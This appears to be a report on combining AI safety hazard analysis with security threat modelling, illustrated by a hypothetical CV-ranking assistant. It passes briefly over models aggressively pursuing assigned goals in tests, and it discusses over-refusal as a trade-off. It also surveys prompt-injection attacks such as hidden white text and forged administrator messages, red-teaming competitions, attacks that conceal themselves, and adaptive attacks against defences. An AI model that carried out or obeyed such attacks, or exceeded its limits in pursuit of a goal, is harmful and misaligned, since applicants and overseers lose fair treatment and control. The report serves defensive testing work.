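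The third event is the hardest to classify. If the model favours a confident style of writing, and an applicant notices and adopts it, Lin and colleagues would call the bias a safety flaw that an adversary can exploit. But this applicant is probably not an adversary, since career advisers routinely tell people to write for their reader. Nobody has altered the system either, and the harm falls on the applicants it passed over.

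*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a critique of AI companies' safety frameworks, measures safety against the risk a society will tolerate and security against a policy the system's owner writes. The company has no rule against confident prose, so an applicant who uses it has not breached the company's security, but the ranking may still be unacceptably unfair to the other applicants. The company can forbid white text in the terms of application, which would make using it a security breach.

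Using one word for everything avoids these arguments but can hide a gap. Qi and colleagues warn that academics may support "AI safety" rules believing they cover attacks, while policymakers used to the narrower meaning leave attacks out. A focus on security can likewise leave out other harms. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a comment by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, the institute limited its focus to harms with a clear perpetrator and put bias out of scope. Under that remit, the institute would not examine the assistant's penalty for career breaks.

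Direction is a better guide than intent for dividing the company's work, because the company can tell who suffers a harm before it knows the cause. It can then record intent as a detail of each cause.

### Hazard analysis: from harm to cause

A hazard analysis starts with the harm and works backwards. For the penalty on career breaks, it would go like this:

1. Name the loss, an outcome that the people concerned would not accept. The definition is broad: *E-LENS* (2025), a method for checking AI systems against ethical requirements, gives loss of fairness as an example. Here a qualified applicant unfairly loses the chance of an interview.
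2. Identify the hazard. The assistant ranks applicants with career breaks below equally qualified applicants without them. This is a hazard even if nobody has yet lost an interview.
3. Trace the causes. The model may have absorbed the pattern from its training data, or the company's scoring instruction may reward "continuous recent experience".
4. Judge severity and likelihood. Khlaaf's second-highest severity class, "critical", includes consequential errors that affect many individuals, which fits this hazard.
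5. Set a safety requirement, add a safeguard and judge the hazard again. Assessors repeat this step until the remaining risk is acceptable.

Khlaaf distinguishes safety requirements from statements of what a system is for, because a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still harm people. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Similarly, the company might want the assistant to rank applicants by their fit with the job description, and require that adding a career break to an otherwise identical CV never changes its rank by more than one place.

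Some older techniques suit this work badly. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the parts of a machine, the ways each can break and the consequences. The method relies on measured rates of random failure, such as how often a valve sticks. Software faults, as Khlaaf explains, are systematic, meaning that the cause remains until someone changes the design. Machine learning adds another difficulty because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so an assistant can mark down career breaks even though none of its parts is broken.

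System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) copes better because it examines control actions, the decisions and commands through which one part of a system affects another. Such an action can cause harm in four ways, and no component has to fail for any of them:

- The system takes a harmful action. The assistant rejects a qualified applicant.
- It omits a necessary one. The assistant does not refer an ambiguous CV to a recruiter.
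- It acts at the wrong time. The assistant sends rejections before it has read all the applications.
- It stops too soon or continues too long. The assistant goes on ranking against an old job description after the recruiter has changed it.

A hazard analysis without an adversary can badly underestimate some causes. Qi and colleagues express the difference mathematically. Reducing accidents means minimising an average:

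minimise E[L(θ, x)]

Here θ stands for the system's settings, x for an ordinary CV, L for the harm that results from ranking it and E for the average over all the CVs that honest applicants send. Resisting attacks means minimising the worst result that an attacker can bring about:

minimise max L(θ, x + a)

The maximum runs over every change a that the attacker is able to make to the CV.

Suppose that a particular phrase sends a CV to the top of the ranking, and that each honest CV has a one-in-a-million chance of containing it. If the company receives 50,000 honest CVs a year, it should expect one such accident every twenty years. A hazard analysis would sensibly put this near the bottom of the list, but an applicant who discovers the phrase can use it every time.

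An adversary can also invalidate calculations that assume backup safeguards fail independently. Suppose a text filter misses one bad ranking in ten and a recruiter's check also misses one in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only one bad ranking in a hundred gets past both. But when white text gets past the filter, the recruiter sees a page that looks normal and can't catch the problem, so one bad ranking in ten gets past both. Bloomfield and colleagues argue more generally that security considerations challenge both the effectiveness and the independence of safety barriers.

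### Threat modelling: from asset to weakness

Threat modelling starts with something worth protecting and looks for ways to reach it. For the white text, the steps would be:

1. Name the asset. The company wants to protect the order of the ranking.
2. Describe the adversary. An applicant has little money and usually one attempt per vacancy. A CV-writing service has hundreds of clients and can learn from all of their results.
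3. Find the entry points. Both can upload CVs, and the applicant can also use the chat.
4. Find the weakness, here the model's openness to prompt injection.
5. Choose controls and test whether they block the route.

The analysts then repeat this for other assets, and Qi and colleagues list many AI examples. An applicant might extract the secret scoring instruction, which is a loss of confidentiality. Someone might upload "sponge examples", inputs designed to use as much computing time and energy as possible, so that the assistant can't process other applications before the deadline.

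The same harm can occur through several routes. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI agents, crosses five ways risk enters a system with seven kinds of impact, giving 35 combinations to consider. For example, an applicant might get at other people's records by asking the chat, or by planting an instruction in a CV that makes the assistant copy those records into a reply. A team that works from a simple list of attacks may close the first route and miss the second.

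Threat modelling's main weakness is that it overlooks harm without an adversary. The career-break penalty has no attacker, entry point or exploit, so it may never appear in a threat model. A less obvious problem is the choice of assets. Companies readily list their databases, models and reputations as assets, but an applicant's fair chance of a job does not belong to the company, so the analysis includes it only if somebody decides to add it.

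### Ways of joining the two

Khlaaf treats threats as one kind of hazard and proposes including them in hazard analysis. To keep the analysis manageable, assessors first define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system should work properly. The idea comes from self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, so testing it in one setting gives little evidence of its safety in another. General-purpose AI models have so many possible uses that Khlaaf considers their risks impossible to assess without such a boundary.

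The domain has five categories, and assessors look for hazards that arise where they meet:

- the application, such as health care or, for the recruitment assistant, "opportunity and livelihood"
- the people involved, including those whom the model judges and the staff who check its work
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which a problem enters, such as training data or an interface
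- protected characteristics, such as age, disability or sex
- assets, such as data, money and computing power

For instance, the company might combine applicants, input data and disability, and ask what happens when a screen-reader-friendly CV has an unusual layout. It can use the same procedure to find attacks as well as accidents. Replacing disability with the applicant database as an asset leads it to consider a planted instruction that extracts records.

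A complete analysis would be very large, because Khlaaf wants assessors to go through all the categories and subcategories. The basic list contains eight kinds of people, nineteen protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which gives 1,064 combinations for a single application before anyone considers the vectors. A company would have to group most of them. Khlaaf illustrates the method with three sample hazards from different industries, which show how to fill in the form but not how well a complete analysis performs. A domain describes the conditions a system is intended for, and attackers try to push the system outside them. The company therefore also needs software that enforces the domain's boundary, for example by refusing file types that the company never tested.

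Security-informed safety has a similar aim but starts from an existing safety case. Assessors review each claim in the case for how an attacker could affect it. Bloomfield and colleagues demonstrate this on an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. They observe that the hazards stay the same, but judgements about how likely a hazard is to cause an accident may change. Their risk assessment adds threat sources and specific attack scenarios to the system description, then focuses on events with large consequences and on differences from the existing analysis.

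Three of the claims they examine carry over well to the recruitment assistant:

- *The delivered product matches the one that the testers evaluated.* The model supplier could change the rented model, or someone could tamper with it on the way.
- *The product will stay safe.* Parts wear out at a fairly predictable rate, but attackers keep learning, so the safeguards weaken even if nothing in the product changes. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this may shorten the planned life of equipment.
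- *The tools that produced the evidence are trustworthy.* An attacker could make a tool withhold its findings. If the company checks rankings with a second language model, an instruction planted in a CV might steer the checker as well.

This approach has official support in Britain. *Security-informed safety*, guidance from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores security. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, found little guidance on how to structure a joint safety and security argument and published its own, *Security Informed Safety* (2025). Many AI companies have no safety case to revise and would first have to write one.

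STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA, needs no existing case. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) traces it to Young and Leveson, who argued that security, like safety, is a property of the whole system. Analysts name the losses, find the hazards, draw the system's chain of control and identify harmful control actions as they would for safety. They add deliberate causes only in the last step, when they work out how each action could come about.

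The harmful action "the assistant rejects a qualified applicant" can result from an accident or an attack. The parser might scramble a two-column CV and lose the applicant's qualifications, or hidden text in other CVs might push the applicant below the cut-off. In both cases, the assistant's picture of the applicants is wrong, so the company can look for safeguards that correct it, whatever the cause. Being able to analyse both causes together makes STPA-Sec the most natural source for a joint table.

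STPA-Sec still depends heavily on the analysts' imagination. *SAMD* (2026), which presents a tool for finding false-data attacks on medical devices that use machine learning, reports that WebSTAMP, an existing STPA-Sec program, has limited ability to automate the analysis of external threats. It also cites earlier uses of the method in self-driving cars and medical devices. Hiring software differs from both because nobody can measure the right ranking of applicants the way an engineer measures a car's speed or a dose of insulin.

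Qi and colleagues want risk managers to consider both the safety and security perspectives explicitly and judge each safeguard separately under each, but they do not propose a single procedure. Training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm even if a determined attacker can get round it, so a successful jailbreak does not make the training worthless. Conversely, good average behaviour is little evidence that a model can resist attacks. As part of their evidence that attention to one perspective can lead people to neglect the other, they note that the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. The count is crude evidence, but it is consistent with their complaint that such reports seldom examine adversarial weaknesses systematically.

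A single taxonomy of attacks and harmful content comes closest to merging hazard analysis with threat modelling. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 more specific subtechniques, and lists 25 types of harmful content. Testers can combine the two lists. For example, pairing each of the taxonomy's five kinds of jailbreak with each type of content gives 125 combinations, and a team can see which of them it has not tested.

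The content list suits a chatbot better than a system that makes decisions. Chang and colleagues include fair behaviour in their definition of AI safety, yet none of the 25 types covers an unfair decision or ranking. The recruitment assistant could pass all 125 tests and still mark candidates down for career breaks. The numbering is also inconsistent, because the main text uses the code AITech-1.3 for prompt injection between several agents, while the appendix uses it for goal manipulation. A taxonomy is useful mainly because it lets different teams mean the same thing by the same label, so a company should record which version it uses.

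### The case for keeping them apart

Several arguments favour separate analyses. The two fields need different skills, and *Beyond Component Testing* notes that they also differ in their assumptions about threats, their standards and their arguments for justifying confidence. Covering one therefore does not cover the other, and a combined total can hide the fact that a team did only half the work. *The Conscience Fallacy* adds that a security mechanism can contribute to safety without establishing it. If a company counts every blocked attack as proof of safety, it may never ask whether the ordinary rankings are fair.

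Separation also helps when organisations share information. Qi and colleagues note that the United States often found it easier to give other countries nuclear safety technology than nuclear security technology, because sharing security technology could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Similarly, the recruitment company can tell customers about the parser's trouble with two-column CVs more freely than it can describe the hidden text that its filter misses.

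Safeguards may also divide between safety and security. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) groups safety with robustness because both rely on measures such as enforced constraints, and security with privacy because both rely on access policies, encryption and monitoring. Where the teams need different tools, a joint meeting may just take more time.

Teams that analyse safety and security separately find conflicts between the two late, or not at all. Qi and colleagues describe how training a machine learning model on attacks can make it more resistant to them but less accurate on ordinary inputs. Each team could approve its own half of that change without seeing how it affects the other half. Qi and colleagues also cite American medical devices, where manufacturers already had a framework for managing safety risks, but it did not expand to cover attackers by itself. The Food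 and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022.

Some safeguards also serve both safety and security. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rules that software enforces on AI agents, observes that the same rule can count as either, depending on the source of risk one has in mind. For example, a rule that lets the chat open only the current applicant's record stops a thief from using it to get other applicants' data, and also keeps the chat from opening the wrong record by mistake.

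Neither side of the argument requires the company to merge everything. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separate Chinese terms for safety and security, states, "Joint analysis does not require conceptual merger." The most defensible arrangement is one list of harms, with separate columns for accidental and deliberate causes and specialists responsible for each. Each team keeps its own expertise and evidence, but both must agree on the safeguard.

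### The recruitment assistant in one table

The company begins by stating the operating domain. It will use the assistant for office and IT vacancies, and accept CVs in English as PDFs of up to ten pages. The assistant may rank applicants, answer questions and draft rejections. Anything else, such as a nursing vacancy or a scanned handwritten CV, goes to a recruiter. A first version of the joint table might then look like this:

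| Harm | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Shared safeguard | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better-qualified applicant loses a place | The parser scrambles a two-column CV | A rival hides an instruction in white text | Compare the extracted text with the visible page; send mismatches to a recruiter | Changes in rank for honest, awkward files and for doctored ones, separately; false alarms |
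| The ranking marks down people with career breaks | The model learned the pattern from past hiring | Someone alters hiring records before retraining | Log changes to training data; test matched CVs before each release | Differences between CVs that vary only in the break; results after planted label changes |
| Style counts for more than skill | The model favours confident prose | A CV service finds and sells the favoured phrases | Extract skills first and rank without the original wording | Changes in rank when testers reword the same facts; spread of stock phrases over time |
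| An applicant's data reach a stranger | The chat opens the wrong record | An applicant coaxes the chat into revealing other records | Let the chat open only the logged-in applicant's record | Tests with similar names; extraction attempts through the chat and through CVs |
| An applicant gets a rejection that nobody reviewed | The assistant treats a draft as final | Hidden text triggers the email tool | Require a recruiter's approval, enforced outside the model | Attempts to send without approval; how often recruiters change a draft |
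| Applications miss the deadline | Many honest applicants send long files | Someone uploads files designed to waste computing time | Limit file size and processing time; offer a manual route | Load tests with real and hostile files; number of honest applicants affected |

The evidence column keeps the two kinds of result apart because attackers adapt to a check and honest applicants do not. Suppose the text comparison in the first row catches 98 of 100 scrambled honest CVs and 98 of 100 doctored ones. The first figure is a fair guide to next year, but the second covers only the tricks that the testers tried. If an applicant finds one of the two tricks that got past the check and publishes it, the catch rate for real attacks could fall towards zero within weeks. The company should therefore also record how long the testers tried and whether they knew how the check worked.

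The deliberate cause in the third row may break no rule, so a security team could easily ignore it. The shared safeguard still helps because the ranking does not use the original wording, so applicants gain nothing from style, whether it is their own or bought. However, the extraction step could introduce its own bias if it recognises a skill only under its usual name.

The approval rule in the fifth row is strong because it does not depend on the model's judgement. Ordinary software enforces the check, so a hidden instruction cannot make the email tool skip it. But the rule still depends on how carefully the recruiter reads each draft. Khlaaf warns that companies often put a person "in the loop" without saying what that person should do, which obscures the risk. If recruiters approve 500 drafts in an hour and change none, the company has very little evidence that the safeguard works, even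 though it can show that the safeguard exists.

Safeguards need their own rows because a safety mechanism can give attackers a new opening, as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* observes. Under the first row, any CV whose extracted text does not match the page goes to a recruiter. An applicant who prefers a human reader can create a mismatch on purpose. If enough people do this, recruiters fall behind, and honest applicants whose files the parser misread wait in the same queue. A popular new CV template that garbles text could cause the same backlog by accident, so the company would add a seventh row listing both causes and look for a safeguard against the delay.

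## One round of adversarial testing for two purposes

The last column of the joint table lists evidence that the recruitment company does not yet have, and adversarial testing can supply most of it. Security testers and safety testers would need the same test copy of the assistant, the same invented CVs and the same logs, so one joint campaign costs less than two separate ones. Testing together also makes it easier to notice when a safeguard that satisfies one group creates a problem for the other.

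### Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products

At Microsoft, one team tests AI systems for both security flaws and harmful content. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 of the team's operations, which covered over 100 products by October 2024. The team began in 2018 by testing for conventional security flaws and attacks on older kinds of machine learning, and has since tested increasingly for harmful content.

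Its threat model describes a failure under five headings: the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, so the same headings work for both. For the penalty on career breaks, the actor would be an honest applicant, the method an ordinary upload, the weakness a pattern the model learned in training, and the impact a lost interview.

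The team starts from possible impacts and works backwards to ways of causing them, much as in a hazard analysis. The team also considers what the model can do. A small model may be unable to read base64, a common text encoding, so hiding commands in base64 would waste the testers' time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give five cases:

| Product | Whom the testers imitated | What they did | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
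| Model that reads images and text | An attacker | Put harmful requests inside an image | The model often complied, though it usually refused such requests as text |
| Language model | A scammer | Got round the safeguards and connected the model to speech software | Automated spoken scams |
| Chatbot | A user in distress | Held long conversations about grief, depression and self-harm | Damage to the user's mental health |
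| Image generator | An ordinary user | Requested 50 images for each prompt that left people's gender open | Gender stereotypes |
| Video-processing application | An attacker | Uploaded a crafted video file | Access to internal resources |

The video case was an ordinary software flaw. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, and a file crafted by an attacker could make the server send requests to internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut off its network access. The recruitment assistant's PDF parser could have a similar flaw, and testers who only typed messages into the chat would not find it.

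Attackers can also combine software flaws with weaknesses in the model. In another operation, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to identify a product's internal functions. It then planted an instruction that made the system write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private user data.

In the study's eight lessons, Bullwinkel and colleagues favour simple attacks on whole products over mathematical attacks on models, because real attackers seldom have the access or money for the mathematical ones. They found harmful content harder to assess than security flaws. Testers can usually reproduce a security flaw and judge its severity, but a harmful reply may appear only occasionally, for reasons nobody can trace, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. They add that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers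 it by accident than when an attacker obtains it on purpose.

The account comes from Microsoft's own staff and gives no overall failure rates, so it is better evidence that one team can do both jobs than that doing so made the products safer.

### Should AI red teaming join cyber red teaming?

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, the older practice of imitating attackers to test computer systems. The main reason it gives is that attackers exploit the easiest weakness, whether in the model or in the software around it. Researchers in the two fields have mostly worked apart. Among the papers it reviews, none of the 69 on cyber red teams describes an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 on AI red teams reports scanning for ordinary software flaws.

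Cyber red teams would bring realistic attacker profiles, formal rules and mature tools. AI specialists would bring experience with unpredictable models and with harm to the public, since cyber teams mainly consider harm to organisations. Sinha and colleagues note that cyber red teaming has already adapted to the internet and cloud services.

Opponents of a merger argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that the wrong structure would hold back a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not distinguish between AI problems and software problems. This is a good answer where there is an attacker, but it does not cover harms that involve none, such as the penalty for career breaks.

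Khlaaf objects to the term "red teaming" because in cybersecurity a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. Testers who get a model to produce harmful text so that its developer can update it later learn nothing about detection or response. Khlaaf would call this boundary testing or stress testing, which uses extreme or unusual inputs to find unknown failures.

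The distinction affects what the company learns. If testers upload 300 doctored CVs over a weekend, a stress test records how the rankings changed. A red-team exercise in Khlaaf's sense also records whether anybody noticed and how long it took to switch off the email tool.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that testers should examine the whole organisation and its use of the system. It traces red teaming to military exercises that challenged a plan's assumptions, and proposes applying it at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. Testers who start with a finished product arrive too late to ask whether the problem needed AI. At the recruitment company, someone might ask why the assistant ranks applicants when it could extract their skills and leave the ranking to a recruiter. The paper also cautions that cybersecurity methods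 may not transfer fully to systems whose behaviour varies from one run to the next.

The company can follow all of this advice if it keeps the results separate. A staged intrusion shows whether staff respond in time, but a good result is not evidence that the rankings are fair or that the company needs the assistant to rank people.

### A joint campaign step by step

At each step of a campaign, security and safety testers want different things, but one set of trials can often serve both:

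| Step | Security tester | Safety tester | Shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole product, including the parser, database and email tool | Every kind of vacancy, applicant and file that the company will accept | One list of harms with accidental and deliberate causes |
| Access | First an applicant's access, then details of the safeguards | The extracted text and every applicant's rank | A private copy of the assistant with full logs |
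| Attacker profile | An applicant with one attempt; a CV service with many clients | The people who lose places when an attack works | Doctored CVs in a pool of honest ones |
| Ordinary-user profile | Careless habits that help an attacker | Applicants with unusual files or career breaks; hurried recruiters | The same CVs with and without a planted command |
| Probing | Any route that works | How often ordinary use goes wrong | People look for new failures; software repeats and varies them |
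| Grading | Did the assistant do what the attacker wanted? | Whom did it harm, and how badly? | Two grades for each trial |
| Repair | Close the route | Prevent the harm, whatever caused it | One change that both testers approve |
| Retest | New attacks by people who know about the repair | Honest files again, to count false alarms | The same trials before and after |
| Record | Attempts, time spent and attackers' knowledge | Applicants and conditions covered | One log with version numbers |

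For example, the testers could write 200 CVs and make four versions of each: a plain one, one with a career break, one with a planted command, and one with both. They would run every version with the hidden-text filter on and off, for a total of 1,600 trials. Security testers would compare versions with and without the command, and safety testers would compare versions with and without the break. Any plain CV that the filter rejects is a false alarm, which matters to both groups.

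CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that any test of a safeguard include a version of the system without it. Otherwise, the company could credit the filter with resistance that the model already had. But fixed tests will reveal only the failures that their designers thought of, so the campaign also needs time for open-ended attempts.

Before testing starts, the company and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which state what the testers may attack, which attackers they will imitate and what will happen to their findings. Sinha and colleagues propose that the company give legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and that the testers stay within the agreed limits.

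The test copy should contain only invented applicants, and its email tool should not be able to reach anyone outside. IBM describes separate incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models aggressively pursued their assigned goals during unusual tests, showing what can happen when isolation or other controls fail.

Testers also need to decide how much to assume the attacker knows. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) follow the cryptographic principle that a defence should hold even against someone who knows how it works. One defence they tested runs a model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model attempts the same actions again. Their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this defence and 95% of the time with that information. If the company tests only with uninformed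 attackers, some of the protection it measures will come from secrecy and could disappear once attackers learn how the defence works.

The way ordinary users phrase their requests also affects security. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts planted instructions to each defence, found that attacks succeed considerably more often when the user's request is vague. A recruiter who types "sort these" may therefore be easier to exploit through a CV than one who lists the criteria. Testers should try hostile CVs with both kinds of request, because testing only with specific ones could make the assistant look more secure than it is.

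### What human testers and automated attackers find

Public competitions provide the largest collections of attacks on AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Gray Swan, a security firm, hosted two with support from government institutes and leading AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second. Both competitions used simulated jobs.

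| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Participants successfully attacked every model in both competitions. In the first, instructions planted in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks in the chat. This suggests that the recruitment company should spend more of its testing budget on attacks planted in CVs than on attacks in the chat.

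The second competition used only planted instructions. In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing the attack in its reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between a model's general capability and its vulnerability was weak and not statistically significant, so the company can't assume that a more capable model is more secure. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the American government's centre for AI standards, says such comparisons between models can help customers choose one.

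Many attacks also work on models they weren't designed for. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked in 44% to 81% of trials on the other models, but none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Another family began with harmless content such as a job application.

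Attacks from other industries may work on the assistant. Entrants produced 1,433 winning attacks in a competition that the cloud company Lambda ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that many were not specific to one kind of work. For instance, a forged approval that deceived an expenses agent used the same kind of persuasion as an attack that inflated a factory's order fiftyfold.

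Participants in the second competition saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a real applicant would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of real attacks. Prizes also shape what people look for, and nobody earned money for finding that an agent treats honest users unfairly, so the safety testers need their own trials.

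Both competitions took place in 2025, and more tests have followed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six editions of the planted-instruction competition up to August 2026 and describes a three-week public contest against agent software in commercial use. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes, according to its *Latest News*.

Automated attackers have improved quickly. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with human participants on selected scenarios and defences. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 OpenAI had an automated attacker that outperformed people on scenarios from the late-2025 competition.

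OpenAI trained GPT-Red against several defending models at once. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack that worked, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting it and finishing their original task. Without the reward for finishing the task, a defender could resist every attack by refusing to do anything. When the defenders learned to block one approach, GPT-Red had to find another.

The researchers also let GPT-Red attack a working vending machine managed by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red used a forged administrator message to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. A security tester would record the forged message, and a safety tester would add that another customer lost an order.

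Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate. Human judgement is also needed to spot subtle failures. Software can submit thousands of matched CVs overnight, but a person should read the assistant's reply to an applicant who says a rejection has left them feeling hopeless. Microsoft's team works with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for such conversations.

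### Two grades for each trial

Dziemian and colleagues used two graders in 32 of their 41 scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack, and the reply had to score above 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the criteria in about 53% of those cases:

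0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085, or 8.5%

The separate figures are more useful to the company than the 8.5%. The 16% shows how often the model obeyed a planted command. The 53% indicates how often the user would have had no warning, which affects how long the harm continues. If the assistant ranks an applicant higher because of white text but mentions an odd instruction in its summary, the recruiter can correct the ranking.

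For the recruitment assistant, a program can calculate how many places each CV moved and which applicants fell below the interview cut-off. A doctored CV that rises six places might push one other applicant below the cut-off or none, depending on where the cut-off lies. Security testers would count the attack as successful either way, but safety testers need to know who lost an interview.

Automatic graders can count failed attacks as successes and successful attacks as failures. Nasr and colleagues found that models used as graders can themselves be manipulated, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. When Wallace and colleagues reran human attacks from the 2025 competition on GPT-5.6, the grader reported one success, which they found to be a mistake when they inspected it. The organisers of the first competition let participants appeal automatic verdicts to human experts.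 The recruitment company could have people check every apparent success and a random sample of apparent failures, since competitors have a reason to appeal only against failures.

### Attackers who adapt to the repair

After testers find a weakness, the developers repair it and the testers try again. Repeating the old attacks shows whether they still work, but an attacker who notices the repair will look for a way around it.

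Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences by designing attacks against each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Two defences that use special prompts to keep a model on its task let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of attacks adapted to them. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the figure rose from 2% to 96%.

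*AutoDojo* found the same pattern using fewer resources, by refining attacks in a small number of attempts. PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of adaptive ones. Some of the ten defences in the benchmark still gave protection, especially those that limit what the surrounding system can do. The company's rule that software must check for a recruiter's approval before sending a rejection is a safeguard of this kind.

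Training against stronger attacks has also produced better results. *GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6, and that fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts then succeeded in the competition scenarios. The test excluded the additional safeguards of a finished product. But GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on harder sets of attacks and tasks that the researchers had kept out of training. *SecPO* (2026), another method of training on attacks, cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 89.1% to 12.3% while keeping the model about as useful as an undefended one.

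These results are a reason not to assume that every defence will fail, but they also show that a figure depends heavily on the attacks used to measure it. A retest should therefore include both the old attacks and new ones devised by people who know about the repair. For example, if the developers add a filter for white text, the testers should have several days to try other ways of hiding text from a recruiter.

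### Repairs that cause other problems

A filter can stop more attacks by rejecting more files, including honest ones. Testers call it over-refusal when a system turns down legitimate requests. If the false-alarm rate from Zhang and colleagues' manual check held for all 2,030 CVs they flagged, a company that rejected every flagged CV would turn away about 280 honest applicants. That is about twice the number who had hidden an outright instruction for the model.

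Nasr and colleagues explain that the filter is difficult to tune because many successful attacks look like ordinary business notes. A filter strict enough to catch them would also catch many genuine notes. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who would include many applicants who copy a trick from the internet.

A model trained to resist attacks can also become less useful. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares an undefended Llama model with two defended versions on simulated banking tasks:

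| Version | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 29.17% | 27.08% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 25.00% | 1.39% |
| Self-reflection training | 36.11% | 5.56% |

The version that blocked the most attacks also completed the fewest tasks. The combined score adds the percentage of tasks completed to the percentage of attacks that failed, which puts the researchers' own method first with 130.55 points against 123.61 for Meta-SecAlign. This formula weights completed tasks and blocked attacks equally. A bank might give blocked attacks more weight if a successful attack could empty an account, and so might a recruitment company if an attack could expose its applicant database. The model is small and the tasks cover a single field, so the figures show that a trade-off can occur but not how large it would be in the assistant.

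Asking a person to approve risky actions avoids some refusals, but it creates work for that person and gives attackers someone to deceive. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes tests in which attackers know a defence's rules and may try to deceive the approver. The tests also measure how useful the system remains and how often it requests approval. If a fix raises the number of requests from five a day to 200, recruiters may start approving them without reading, which gives an attacker a better chance of getting a harmful action approved.

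Changes made for other reasons can also weaken security. Some models reason before they answer, and the company might switch this off to make the assistant faster. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks on the Kimi K2 model, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without it. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak.

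A replacement model can improve one grade and worsen the other. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better overall than the older Nova 1 Premier. But when it carried out a harmful action, its reply met the concealment and other criteria 37.8% of the time, up from 33.2% for the older model. If the company looked only at the overall attack success rate, it would miss that users were less likely to notice the attacks that worked.

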